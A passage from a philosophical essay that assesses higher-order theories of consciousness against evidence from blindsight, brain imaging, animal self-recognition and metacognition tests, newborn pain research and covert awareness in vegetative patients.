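This explains why we never feel our livers at work, but an implant could in principle give someone immediate, unprompted thoughts about her bilirubin. She might then know about it as directly as she knows about a headache, but she seems unlikely to feel it as she feels a headache. If she would not, the pain must contribute something that the liver state lacks. Rosenthal can say that the pain has sensory qualities, which he thinks can occur unconsciously, and that the thought makes her aware of them. But then it is unclear what happens when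 someone has the thought without the pain.

### When the thought is wrong

A thought about one's own mind can be mistaken. Weisberg and Rosenthal compare three people who all have the thought "I, myself, am seeing red". The first has a visual state of red, the second a visual state of green, and the third no visual state. Weisberg and Rosenthal say that all three have an experience like seeing red, because how things seem to people depends on how they represent their own minds.

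The third case causes the most trouble. If nothing but the thought is needed for the experience, it is unclear what the first-order state contributes in ordinary cases. There also seems to be a contradiction, which Sebastián sets out using two claims:

1. A state is conscious if and only if its subject is aware of herself as being in it.
2. Having an experience just is being in a conscious state.

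The third person is aware of herself as seeing red, and higher-order theorists say she has an experience. But the state she is aware of does not exist, so she is not in it. By the second claim, she has no experience.

One response, which Gennaro defends, is that there is no experience if the first-order state is missing, whatever the subject thinks. Kriegel gets the same result by holding that a conscious state must have both a first-order and a higher-order part. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that a person with only the higher-order state would still be aware of herself as seeing red, which by the transitivity principle should be enough for experience. Having both parts in one state also does not prevent mistakes, since a first-order part representing green could combine with a judgement that one is seeing yellow. Vincent Picciuto tries to rule this out by having the higher-order part quote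 the perception, as a sentence can quote a word without describing it.

Weisberg and Rosenthal accept the odd result that someone can be in a conscious state that does not exist. They compare such a person to Macbeth, who is in a sense aware of a dagger that does not exist. The comparison explains how things can seem a certain way to her. But Macbeth's hallucination exists even though the dagger does not, and the dispute is about where in her mind the experience corresponding to his hallucination is.

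Richard Brown gives the most straightforward answer, that the experience is the higher-order state itself. That state exists in all three cases, so the contradiction disappears. Sebastián reaches much the same position by distinguishing the state that gives someone an experience from the state that the experience tells her she is in. The drawback, as Weisberg and Rosenthal complain, is that there is then nothing it is like to be in pain, only something it is like to represent oneself as being in pain. On this version, experience consists in representing oneself, which is a stronger claim than saying that experience requires it.

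Rosenthal cites some dental patients who say that drilling hurts although the nerves in the tooth are dead. Once the dentist explains this, they notice only noise and vibration. Rosenthal thinks that fear and vibration made them believe they were in pain, and that this belief was enough for them to experience pain. But the dead nerves show only that the pain did not start in the tooth. Expecting pain may have produced an ordinary first-order pain in the brain, just as expecting relief can reduce pain.

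Ned Block, a leading critic of higher-order theories, asks why a mere thought should be awful in the way that pain is. Rosenthal and Weisberg answer that conscious pain is nothing more than seeming to be in pain. They may be right, but this doesn't explain how a thought without any sensation could make someone cry out or beg the dentist to stop. Block's point is a strong reason to think the first-order state contributes to how pain feels, which Rosenthal's theory denies. Farrell (2017), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness*, goes further and concludes that higher-order theories fail as accounts of experience.

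Rosenthal (2026), in *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, replies that these theories don't imply that these mistakes ever happen, and that a theorist who dislikes them can stipulate that they don't. He thinks smaller mistakes do happen and support his view. In change blindness experiments, people fail to notice a large change in a picture, though their visual systems have registered it. Rosenthal thinks they are aware of seeing the old feature while they are actually in a state that represents the new one.

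Another possible explanation of the results is that people who miss a change consciously see the new feature but fail to compare it with the old one. Fred Dretske imagined a similar case, in which someone examines two pictures, one of which has an extra spot. She sees every spot but cannot say how the pictures differ. If so, people who miss a change are accurately aware of their experience and are wrong only about whether the picture has changed.

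### Does awareness make a state conscious, or follow from it?

Silins argues in *The Conscious Theory of Higher-Orderness* that even if we are aware of every conscious state, the awareness may not be what makes the state conscious. Someone sits down on a park bench and feels that it is wet. Higher-order theorists say that the feeling is conscious because she is aware of it. Silins proposes that she is aware of it because it is conscious. The two views fit the transitivity principle equally well, since the principle is only that consciousness and awareness go together.

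Much of the case for higher-order theories therefore supports his view too. If we are aware of our conscious perceptions and not of our unconscious ones, awareness is a good way to tell them apart, but it need not be what makes a perception conscious, just as a fever distinguishes people with flu from healthy people without causing the flu.

The reversal also avoids the objections. Silins claims that a conscious state produces awareness, not that awareness makes anything conscious, so it doesn't matter that a stone stays unconscious when someone is aware of it. He can also allow mistaken thoughts about states that do not exist, because he doesn't claim that awareness guarantees a conscious state. And he needs no second awareness to make the first one effective, so there is no regress.

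Silins concludes that anyone who accepts the transitivity principle should prefer his view. But one reason it faces fewer objections is that it leaves more unexplained. Higher-order theorists try to say what makes a feeling of wetness conscious, whereas Silins leaves that to some other theory, perhaps a first-order one. He also has little direct evidence for his order of explanation. He appeals to a sense that a conscious state we are unaware of is absurd *because* conscious states make us aware of them, and many people may have no such sense. Still, he shows that the usual arguments for higher-order theories do not establish their conclusion.

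Silins's view would not make it any easier to attribute feeling to a severed cord. If every experience makes its subject aware of it, something that cannot be aware of its own states has no experiences, just as on Rosenthal's theory. But on Rosenthal's theory, it makes sense for an investigator to ask first whether a creature can think about its own mind. On Silins's, the awareness may be very simple and come with any experience, so failing a test of self-directed thought is much weaker evidence that a creature feels nothing.

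### Blindsight

Damage to the part of the brain that first receives visual signals can leave people blind in part of their field of view. Some of them can still respond to things there, an ability called blindsight. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments with a patient known as DB. He did only slightly better than chance when researchers asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, but he was clearly accurate when he reached with a finger instead, especially with larger targets. He could also tell an X from an O well above chance.

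Rosenthal says that DB had visual states but was not aware of being in them. This explanation is consistent with DB's case, but so are others. A first-order theorist can say that a perception is conscious when it is available for belief and reasoning, and that DB's perceptions were available only to guide movements and forced guesses. On this account, DB's perceptions were unconscious because he could not use their information freely, not because he lacked a thought about himself.

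Some blindsight patients may have poor conscious vision instead of none. *Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) reports the usual blindsight results from a patient called GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR's vision was conscious, though severely degraded. *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight* reports a similar change in a patient called SL. When she described what she saw on a graded scale, she did no better than chance on the trials where she said she was guessing. A yes-or-no question can apparently make faint experience look like no experience. These two cases make blindsight less secure as evidence for unconscious seeing, though they don't show that it is never unconscious.

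### Equal performance with unequal awareness

Blindsight patients also see much less well than other people, so a difference in their brains may reflect how well they see rather than whether they are aware of seeing. In 2006 Lau and Richard Passingham tried to separate the two in healthy volunteers. They briefly showed a square or a diamond, followed it with a second shape that made the first hard to see, and varied the delay between them. Volunteers identified the first shape equally well at two of the delays, but at the longer of these they more often said they had seen it rather than guessed. Brain scans linked this difference to activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, the area behind the forehead.

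Rosenthal counts this as support because he thinks higher-order thoughts almost certainly occur there. But Ali Jannati and Vincent Di Lollo argued in 2012 that people were judging different features of the display at the two delays. They replicated the original result, but it disappeared when everyone had to judge the same feature. The extra prefrontal activity could also come from deciding what to report.

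Even if the result stands, people may have seen the shape at both delays, only more often or more confidently at one than at the other. *Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception* calls this relative blindsight. In absolute blindsight, awareness disappears completely while performance survives. The paper reports no evidence of absolute blindsight in healthy people. Such evidence would have supported higher-order theories much more strongly.

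### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

If experience depends on higher-order thoughts in the prefrontal cortex, destroying that area should abolish or greatly reduce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that people with extensive damage there, including lobotomy patients, remain conscious. They still see colours and shapes, whereas a small injury to a specific part of the visual cortex can leave someone blind or unable to see motion. Benjamin Kozuch has used such cases to argue against higher-order theories in several papers, including one in 2022.

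The cases are persuasive against the claim that one small prefrontal area produces all higher-order thoughts, but less decisive against the claim that a larger network does. Few injuries destroy the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides, and the remaining tissue may take over some of the lost functions. Gennaro places higher-order thoughts largely outside the prefrontal cortex, including in areas further back that are active when people think about minds. This protects his theory from Kozuch's argument, but prefrontal activity in scans then no longer supports it.

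Experiments that temporarily disrupt the prefrontal cortex have given mixed results. In 2010, Rounis and colleagues applied magnetic pulses to this area, and people became worse at judging how well they had seen a shape, though they identified it as accurately as before. A higher-order theorist would expect this result. But Daniel Bor and colleagues tried to reproduce the effect in 2017 and did not find it. Even if the effect is real, the pulses may have impaired people's judgment of how well they saw without changing what they saw.

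### The 2025 test of rival theories

In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a large experiment in *Nature* that tested two theories of consciousness, integrated information theory and global workspace theory. The consortium included supporters of both, who had agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted. Integrated information theory predicted sustained synchrony within the back of the brain, and global workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity both when a picture appeared and when it vanished. The team recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols. They did not find the sustained synchrony, and mostly did not find the burst when a picture vanished.

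Higher-order theories predict neither effect, so neither failure counts against them. The experiment also could not have tested their central claim, because all the pictures were easy to see. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare cases in which people represent themselves as seeing something with cases in which they don't, while their visual systems register the same thing in both.

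One result does bear on where higher-order thoughts might be. The team could tell from prefrontal activity what category of thing someone was looking at, but not which way it was facing, although people could plainly see both. If prefrontal thoughts specify every detail of an experience, the direction should have been detectable there too. This is evidence against a version of Rosenthal's theory that places such detailed thoughts in the prefrontal cortex, but it is mild, because the recordings may have missed a weak or scattered signal. It barely affects Lau's theory, since his monitor only has to mark a visual signal as real, not copy what it represents.

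## If self-consciousness is required, which animals and infants lack experience?

Blindsight patients and volunteers in brain scanners can say what they saw. A dog or a newborn baby can't, and if experience requires self-consciousness, it may have no experiences to describe. The argument for this conclusion is short:

1. Experience requires a certain capacity, such as being able to think about one's own mental states.
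2. This animal or infant lacks that capacity.
3. So it has no experiences.

If consciousness requires self-consciousness, and animals and infants lack self-consciousness, then they have no experience. Peter Carruthers once accepted this conclusion for most animals. Rocco Gennaro and David Rosenthal accept the requirement but deny that animals and infants lack self-consciousness. Others are so confident that babies feel pain that they reject the requirement.

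How far that confidence counts against the requirement depends on how sure they are of the second premise. Let *R* stand for "the requirement is true", *L* for "newborns lack the capacity" and *E* for "newborns have experiences". *R* and *L* together rule out *E*, so

$$P(R)\le P(\text{not }E)+P(\text{not }L)$$

Someone who is 95 per cent sure that newborns have experiences and 90 per cent sure that they lack the capacity for self-consciousness can give at most a 15 per cent chance to the claim that consciousness requires self-consciousness. To raise that limit, a defender of the claim must persuade them to be less sure about newborns' experiences or about their lack of self-consciousness.

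### Carruthers changes his mind

In *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much* (2005), Carruthers still held that a perception is conscious only if the creature having it can think about it as a perception. He doubted that chimpanzees could do this, and thought that if they couldn't, probably no other animal could. He was happy to count chimpanzees or dolphins as conscious if they turned out to have such thoughts.

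Most people find it hard to believe that a cat feels nothing. Carruthers attributed this to the way we imagine a cat's experience. When we wonder how a garden looks to a cat, we picture it from the cat's height, and because our picture is conscious, we suppose that the cat's view is too. This explains how we could be wrong about cats but gives no reason to think we are. We imagine other people's experiences in the same way, and we are right to think those are conscious.

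The philosopher Robert Lurz offered a better reason for the common belief. We explain what people do by citing their conscious experiences, and animals do many of the same things. Carruthers answered with the example of a woman and a monkey who each pick a ripe fruit because it looks red. The woman's perception also represents how the fruit seems to her, but she would have made the same choice if her perception had represented only the colour. If he is right, the monkey's choice is not evidence for or against its having conscious experience, and the case against animal experience depends entirely on his theory of human experience.

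He later gave up that theory for global workspace theory, on which a perception is conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems, including memory and planning. Many animals' brains do something similar, but he argued in his 2019 book, *Human and Animal Minds*, that there is no fact of the matter about whether these animals are conscious. According to Simon's review of the book, he doesn't think this affects how we should treat animals, because he denies that consciousness is what matters morally.

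In *5. The Positive Semantic Argument*, a post on the Brains Blog, Carruthers argues that there is no fact about whether monkeys or human infants have experiences. We grasp what experience is by attending to our own and thinking of "states like *this*". He thinks that which other states count as like this depends on what we would be disposed to judge, not on any special inner quality. He compares this to saying "this is the sort of neighbourhood where we should live" without being able to say what sort it is. There is still a fact about whether another neighbourhood is of that sort, because someone with the same dispositions could go and look. To check a monkey's mind in this way, we would need those dispositions to operate inside the monkey. But the monkey could then reflect on its own perceptions, and would no longer have the mind we were asking about. The same applies to infants. On this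 view, a creature no longer needs to be capable of reflection to have experiences, but there is no fact about whether it has them unless it is.

In *Global Workspace Theory and Animal Consciousness* (2020), Jonathan Birch accuses Carruthers of a double standard. We ordinarily assume that consciousness does not come in degrees and that there is always a fact about whether a creature has it. Carruthers treats the first assumption as one that future science could not overturn, yet he expects the second to be overturned. Birch adds that consciousness may turn out to depend on a core broadcasting mechanism, which an animal could determinately have.

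"States like this" may refer to an underlying process that we have yet to identify, as "water" referred to H₂O before anyone knew chemistry. If so, the monkey either has the process or lacks it, whatever it can think about. Carruthers says that our concept of experience implies nothing about what underlies it. But a delirious adult may be no better at reflecting than an infant, and few would say there is no fact about whether the adult is in pain. Carruthers can reply that the adult still has the mechanisms for reflection, but it is unclear why they should make the difference when they aren't working.

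### How simple can a thought about oneself be?

Gennaro argues that the thoughts higher-order theories require are simple enough for many animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his attempts to specify such a thought. In 1996 he suggested "this is different from that", where "this" and "that" are the animal's experiences of red and of green. But the animal could instead be thinking about a berry and a leaf, and it is hard to see how its thought could be about experiences unless it had some concept of experience.

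In 2004 Gennaro suggested the simpler concept of seeing green. An animal can track where another animal's eyes are pointing, and in that sense know what the other animal sees, without treating seeing as something mental. A concept of seeing as a mental state would suit his purpose, but it is harder to attribute to most species.

By 2012 Gennaro was relying more on experiments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work with scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. Days after hiding crickets, which rot, and nuts, which keep, the jays knew what they had hidden, where, and when. Gennaro takes this as evidence that they remember their own past, and so have a concept of self. In another experiment, rhesus monkeys stole grapes while a human competitor was looking away, and they preferred a silent container to one whose noise would alert the competitor.

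A jay could store the fact that crickets went into a hole three days ago without representing itself as remembering this. The monkeys come closer to what Gennaro needs, since they may understand that others hear things, but they would still have to apply that idea to their own hearing.

Rosenthal thinks such thoughts arise much earlier in life and in many more species. In *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness* (2025), he argues that a baby has to learn which sights go with which sounds, for example that its mother's face goes with her voice. No single sense can represent this connection, so the baby must represent it in thought. He concludes that these thoughts are about the baby's own sensations and make those sensations conscious. Animals face the same task, so many probably have conscious sensations too. He doubts that animals or young infants have conscious *thoughts*, because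 he thinks we become aware of our thoughts by learning to talk about them.

The obvious objection is that the baby could connect its mother's face with her voice without ever thinking about its own sensations. Rosenthal replies that the baby has access to those features only through its sensations. That is true, but the baby could use its sensations without representing them, just as a driver who can see the road only through the windscreen doesn't have to think about the glass.

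### Marks and mirrors

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup tested whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors. He gave four young ones a mirror for ten days. At first they treated the reflection as a stranger, but within a few days they were using it to inspect parts of their bodies that they couldn't otherwise see. He then anaesthetised them and put red dye on one eyebrow ridge and the top of the opposite ear. After waking, they touched the marks more than 25 times as often with the mirror as without it. Chimpanzees that had never used a mirror ignored the marks, and so did monkeys that had used one for two weeks.

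Most children pass a version of this test between about 18 months and two years. In 2006 one of three Asian elephants passed.

The most surprising results come from the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. Masanori Kohda and colleagues injected a brown, parasite-like mark under the skin of the throat. In 2019 they reported that three of four fish scraped their throats after seeing the mark in a mirror. All 14 fish in a 2022 follow-up did the same, and only when a mirror was present. Gallup suspected that the injection irritated the fish, or that they reacted by instinct to anything resembling a parasite. Irritation alone can't explain why they needed the mirror. They also didn't scrape when they saw another fish with the same mark, which counts against a simple instinct. But they didn't scrape at blue or green marks either, so they seem to have cared about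 parasites rather than any change in their appearance.

In 2023 the team showed each of eight wrasse photographs of itself with a mark on the throat, and six scraped their own throats. A photograph doesn't move when the fish moves, so these six must have remembered what they looked like.

Newen and Montemayor argue that tests without language can reveal reflexive self-consciousness in animals. A fish that passes the mirror test seems to represent something like "that is my throat", which includes the "I" that Rosenthal's theory requires. But in doing so it does not represent itself as seeing, hurting or having any other mental state, so the mirror test can't establish either the higher-order or the reflective kind of self-consciousness. Failing the test is even less informative, because an animal may rely on smell, avoid eye contact or have no interest in a spot of dye. Few people think that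 a one-year-old who ignores the mark feels no pain.

### Declining a hard question

A more relevant test lets an animal decline a question it is likely to get wrong. In 2007 Allison Foote and Jonathon Crystal played rats a noise lasting between two and eight seconds. A rat earned six food pellets for correctly classing the noise as short or long, and none for a mistake. On some trials it could decline the question and collect three pellets. The rats declined more often when the length was close to the boundary between short and long. On these lengths they also did better when they had chosen to answer than when they had no choice, which suggests they could tell when they were unsure.

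In 2008 J. David Smith and colleagues showed that simple learning could produce such results. Let *x* be the length that the rat's nervous system registers. The learned pull towards answering "short", *s*(*x*), is strongest for the shortest noises, and the pull towards "long", *l*(*x*), is strongest for the longest. Declining always earns the same reward, so its pull, *d*, is constant. The rat follows the strongest pull, and therefore declines when

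$$d>\max\{s(x),\,l(x)\}$$

In the middle of the range both *s* and *l* are weak, so the rat declines. The rule also explains why the rat scores better on questions it chooses to answer. The same noise registers as slightly longer on some trials than on others, and the rat answers only when *x* falls clearly to one side, which is when it is most likely to be right. The rule explains both results without representing the rat or its uncertainty.

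Robert Hampton's 2001 experiment with two rhesus monkeys is harder to explain as a reaction to something the animals could see. A monkey saw a picture. After a delay, but before the test pictures appeared, it chose whether to take a memory test. Finding the original among four pictures earned a peanut, and declining the test earned a less attractive pellet. Both monkeys were more accurate on tests they had chosen than on tests they could not refuse. When Hampton showed no picture at the start, they declined more often. They had no picture in front of them when they chose, so their choices must have depended on something like the strength of a memory. But a weak memory could make a monkey decline without the monkey representing it as a memory, much as an empty stomach makes it eat.

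Higher-order theorists disagree about such results. Rosenthal says that this kind of monitoring must represent the animal's mental states, and that the thoughts his theory requires are even less demanding than the monitoring. Berger and Mylopoulos (2024), in *HOTT and heavy*, defend the same theory but allow that the monitoring might not involve concepts of mental states. If so, it would be more like the signal-checking in Hakwan Lau's theory than the self-directed thought in Rosenthal's.

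Rosenthal also draws on Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig's experiment with three macaques whose left visual cortex had been surgically removed, which should leave them with blindsight on the right. The monkeys touched the place on a screen where a stimulus had appeared. On some trials, they could instead touch a spot that meant "no stimulus". For stimuli on the right, they chose "no stimulus" whenever they could, but often touched the correct place when that option was missing. They never chose "no stimulus" for stimuli on the left, and Rosenthal infers that they saw those stimuli consciously.

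This is some of the best evidence that monkeys have experiences, because it reproduces a contrast that people describe in words. It doesn't quite prove the point, because someone who thinks that all monkey vision is unconscious can say that only the signal from the healthy side was strong enough to rule out "no stimulus". None of these tasks could separate pre-reflective self-awareness from experience itself, either.

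### Newborns

For much of the twentieth century, surgeons routinely operated on babies without anaesthesia, partly because they thought babies' brains were too immature for them to feel pain. In *Are Infants Conscious?*, Passos-Ferreira (2023) argues that newborns have experiences. She first points out that babies cry, grimace and pull their limbs away when something hurts them. She accepts that this is weak evidence of pain, because withdrawal can be a spinal reflex, and in newborns a light touch may set it off.

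Brain scans are more informative. When researchers poked adults and newborns with a blunt rod, 18 of the 20 brain regions that became active in the adults also did so in the newborns. The two exceptions were the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, which are involved in emotion and motivation. The babies' brains responded to a force of 128 millinewtons much as the adults' did to 512. Critics point out that a loud noise or a bright light can activate most of the same regions, so the scans may show only that the poke caught the baby's attention.

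Passos-Ferreira adds a test from the philosopher Michael Tye, who takes flexible behaviour as a sign of experience. Newborns pass, since they adjust to new situations and refuse milk that is too hot. But Pflüger's spinal frogs, which used the other foot when one was missing, might also pass, and she does not say why they should fail. The brain evidence is stronger because it shows the signal reaching a cortex organised much like an adult's.

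Other researchers look for brain activity that accompanies reported experience in adults. In 2013 Sid Kouider and colleagues briefly showed faces to infants aged five to fifteen months. They found a weaker, slower version of an electrical wave that appears when adults say they have seen something. However, comatose patients can produce a similar wave, and some conscious adults don't.

The encyclopedia entry *Infant Consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira, 2026) describes another sign of experience, the attentional blink. Adults who watch a rapid stream of pictures often miss a target that comes too soon after another, and infants' brains show a similar lapse. A study of masking gives less support to early experience. A second image can stop adults from seeing one that came just before it, but babies under about seven months still perceive the first image. Some theorists think the second image works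 by disrupting feedback within the visual system, and that experience depends on this feedback. If they are right, the apparent absence of this feedback in young babies would count against early experience. But the babies perceived an image that adults miss, so it would be odd to conclude from this that they experienced nothing.

Many of these studies tested babies several months old, so they provide less evidence about experience at birth. *Consciousness in the cradle*, a 2023 review, still concludes that recent research favours the view that experience begins at or soon after birth, rather than around the first birthday or later.

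Brain development poses a problem for the more demanding theories. Connections between nerve cells are densest at about 3 months in sensory areas but at about 15 months in the frontal cortex. If the thoughts that make states conscious depend on a mature frontal cortex, babies may go for months without experience. Passos-Ferreira thinks it more plausible that the theories require too much, and the pain evidence makes that judgement reasonable. A higher-order theorist can still say that the newborn's pain is real but unfelt, so the evidence does not independently refute these theories.

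### Are the theories too human?

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the ethics of suffering on his website Reducing Suffering, thinks higher-order views are parochial. In his view, we come to think reflection is essential because we notice our experiences only by reflecting on them. He also argues that reflection comes in degrees, with no obvious point at which it becomes the kind that matters. A program that assigns work to other computers and marks one as "failed" when it stops sending signals has a crude summary of another process. If that is too simple to count, he asks why the human version is the right one.

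Berger and Mylopoulos reply that higher-order theories start from the transitivity principle, which favours no species. Rosenthal adds that we have to start with human beings, because we know what "conscious" refers to from our own case. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but the principle doesn't require awareness to be a *thought* about oneself. The exclusion of animals depends on that further claim, which needs its own defence.

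Tomasik's point about degrees doesn't refute the requirement either, since baldness has no sharp boundary, yet some people are bald. He also says that he uses "higher-order theories" loosely, and he doesn't regard consciousness as an objective property. He mainly asks which kinds of processing we ought to care about, and a higher-order theorist could agree with him about that.

### What each view implies

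The table shows which beings have experiences according to each view. The frog is intact, and the patient has squeezed a hand when told to but has not answered a question about pain.

| Being | Reflective requirement | Higher-order requirement | Pre-reflective requirement | First-order theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated spinal cord | No | Probably no | Undetermined | Probably no |
| Frog | No | Undetermined | Undetermined | Probably yes |
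| Newborn | Probably no | Undetermined | Undetermined | Probably yes |
| Anaesthetised patient who squeezes on command | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Probably yes |
| Awake adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The pre-reflective requirement leaves four cases open because it has no test of its own. We have to judge them by other evidence of experience, which is much stronger for the newborn and the patient than for the cord.

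A frog has to coordinate what it sees with what it touches. If Rosenthal is right that this requires thoughts about sensations, frogs may meet the higher-order requirement, but they probably don't meet it if they can coordinate the two senses by connecting features of the world. Lau's theory requires only signal-checking, and nobody has shown whether frogs have the right kind of signal-checking.

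Versions of higher-order theory differ on whether newborns have experiences. Gennaro thinks infants acquire the necessary concepts within their first year, so a day-old baby may not have them yet. On Rosenthal's view, higher-order thoughts come from learning that begins in early infancy, so they may also be missing at birth. Uriah Kriegel thinks a mental state can represent itself without any concepts, so on his view a newborn could have experiences from the start.

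The patient has the concepts she needs, but the anaesthetic may have left her unable to use them. She can obey "squeeze my hand" by understanding the words, without thinking about her own state, so it remains open on both the reflective and higher-order views whether she has experience. If she then signals that she is in pain, she probably does on both views.

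## How can experience be detected in people who cannot respond?

A severe brain injury can leave someone unable, for months or years, to give any sign of what they feel. Doctors classify such patients mainly by their behaviour at the bedside. Patients in a coma do not open their eyes. Those in a vegetative state open their eyes at times but show no sign of noticing anything. Minimally conscious patients show some sign, such as following a moving object with their eyes, and the more able sometimes obey a command. People with locked-in syndrome are aware but almost completely paralysed, and many can answer questions only by moving their eyes up and down. A doctor who misses those movements may conclude that the patient is vegetative.

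Researchers hope to avoid such mistakes by recording brain activity. They look for a measure that tracks experience in people who can say what they experience, then apply it to people who can't.

### Carrying a measure over from people who can report

This requires the same kind of assumption as carrying evidence from intact people over to a severed spinal cord. Let *M* stand for some pattern of brain activity and *E* for "this person is having an experience". The ratio between the probabilities of *M* with and without experience has to be about the same in both groups:

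$$\frac{P(M\mid E,\ \text{reports})}{P(M\mid \text{not }E,\ \text{reports})}\approx\frac{P(M\mid E,\ \text{cannot report})}{P(M\mid \text{not }E,\ \text{cannot report})}$$

The assumption fails if *M* depends on reporting rather than on experience. A volunteer who presses a button when she sees a face also has to decide what she saw and move a finger. If researchers mistake the brain activity behind that decision for a sign of seeing, they will conclude that a patient who can see but can't make decisions is blind.

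Inferring experience from a signal also fails if injuries or drugs change the signal without changing the experience. The monitors that anaesthetists use gave readings in the range for surgical anaesthesia when volunteers were paralysed but wide awake.

Researchers may also have labelled the known cases wrongly. If they count every motionless patient under anaesthesia as unconscious, that group will include some who were dreaming and perhaps some who would have squeezed a hand when asked if a muscle relaxant had not paralysed it. A measure fitted to those labels will tend to miss the same experiences in other people.

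Nobody can check the right-hand side of the formula directly. The best available safeguard is to test a measure on very different people who can report their experiences, including some with brain injuries. A measure that works in all of them is less likely to depend on a peculiarity of one group.

### Imagining tennis

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a road accident five months earlier. They told her to imagine playing tennis for 30 seconds, then to rest, and repeated this several times. In other trials they told her to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. Activity rose in an area that helps to plan movements during the tennis trials, and in areas that deal with places and routes during the walking trials. Healthy volunteers given the same instructions produced the same two patterns.

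Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have triggered the first pattern automatically. Owen's team replied that automatic responses to a word fade within seconds, whereas the patient's response lasted until they told her to rest. They also played a healthy volunteer sentences such as "The man enjoyed playing tennis", which did not produce the pattern. A test on one volunteer is limited evidence, but it is hard to see how an automatic response could last half a minute and stop on request.

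Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) gave similar instructions to 54 patients, 23 of them vegetative and 31 minimally conscious. Five produced the right patterns. When doctors examined those five again at the bedside, they found some sign of awareness in only three. The team then asked one patient simple questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander, and told him to imagine tennis for one answer and walking for the other. The scans matched the correct answer to five of the six questions and showed almost no activity for the sixth.

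This is much better evidence than the original result. Someone choosing at random would get all five answers right only once in 32 attempts. The questions did not mention tennis or houses, so the patient had to understand each question, recall the answer and remember which kind of imagery stood for it. A sceptic could still claim that the patient did all this without any experience, as Huxley claimed of the sergeant who wrote letters during his spells, but by that standard a healthy adult's spoken answer would not show experience either.

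In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian whose doctors had considered him vegetative for more than a decade, whether he was in pain. His scans indicated that he was not. This was a full report, though he gave it through a scanner instead of by speech or gesture. Patients who only follow the command to imagine tennis have not described any experience, but they too have to hear, understand and cooperate. The scanner therefore gives some patients a new way to report, but the method still depends on a report.

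### How many patients follow commands covertly?

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study so far. Six centres in several countries tested 353 adults with brain scans, EEG or both. Depending on the centre, patients had to imagine playing tennis, imagine or attempt opening and closing a hand, or pick out certain sights or sounds. Of the 241 patients who obeyed no commands at the bedside, 60 (25 per cent) produced the expected brain activity on at least one test.

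That figure combines two groups. Of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20 per cent) responded. The other 32 responders were among 101 minimally conscious patients, who had already shown signs of awareness. The test revealed that these 32 understood language, which is important for their care. "Covert awareness", meaning awareness that shows in brain activity but not in behaviour, properly describes only the 28. *Can she hear me?*, a recent article about suffering in such patients, says that up to one in four vegetative patients may respond, but one in five is closer to these results.

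Neither figure measures how common covert awareness is in hospitals generally. Bodien and colleagues tested people who could reach specialist centres, including some whose families had enrolled them, and the patients with older injuries had survived long enough to take part. The proportion of responders ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another.

#### Why failing the test means little

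The study also included 112 patients who did obey commands or speak intelligibly at the bedside. Only 43 passed a scanner or EEG test, so the tests missed 62 per cent of these responsive patients. Healthy volunteers sometimes fail too. The centres had tried out their methods on small groups of them, and between 70 and 100 per cent passed.

The tasks are hard. A patient who can squeeze a hand once may be unable to keep imagining a tennis match for several minutes. Patients also drift in and out of alertness, and the researchers set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false positives.

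Bodien and colleagues give no measured rate of false alarms, but we can see what different rates would imply. Let *T* stand for "the patient passes" and *F* for "the patient can follow commands". If the tests pass 38 per cent of patients who can follow commands and 5 per cent of those who can't, then

$$\frac{P(T\mid F)}{P(T\mid \text{not }F)}\approx\frac{0.38}{0.05}\approx 8,\qquad \frac{P(\text{not }T\mid F)}{P(\text{not }T\mid \text{not }F)}\approx\frac{0.62}{0.95}\approx 0.65$$

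Passing the test multiplies the odds that the patient can follow commands by about eight, while failing lowers them by only about a third. If the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, passing multiplies the odds by 38, but failing lowers them only slightly more than before.

Failing these tests is even weaker evidence about experience. A patient who can no longer understand speech would fail even if they were in pain, and so would a newborn baby. In *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It*, Block asks whether some vegetative patients might be conscious but unable to think well enough to imagine tennis, a question these tests can't answer.

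#### Are the passes genuine?

The difficulty of the tasks makes false positives less likely, because random brain activity rarely starts and stops in time with a series of instructions. But researchers have made errors. In 2011 Damian Cruse and colleagues reported that EEG recordings showed 3 of 16 vegetative patients following commands. Andrew Goldfine and colleagues reanalysed the recordings in 2013 with a stricter statistical test, and none of the three results remained statistically significant.

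Suppose each method in the 2024 study gave a false positive for one patient in 20. Of the 241 patients, 79 had both a scan and an EEG, and so had two chances of a false positive. We would then expect at most about 16 false positives in total, which would leave more than 40 genuine ones.

The results also suggest that most passes were genuine. Of the patients with traumatic brain injuries, 36 per cent passed, compared with 9 per cent of those whose brains had lost oxygen, usually because the heart had stopped. If passes were due to chance, the two rates would be similar. In earlier studies, patients who passed soon after an injury also recovered faster and were better off a year later.

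Among patients who had both tests, scan and EEG results agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. If both tests detect the same ability, a patient who passes one should be more likely than others to pass the other, even though each test misses many people. Bodien and colleagues suggest that patients' awareness may have fluctuated between tests, or that the tests measure different abilities. Either could be right, but passing both tests is stronger evidence of awareness than passing one.

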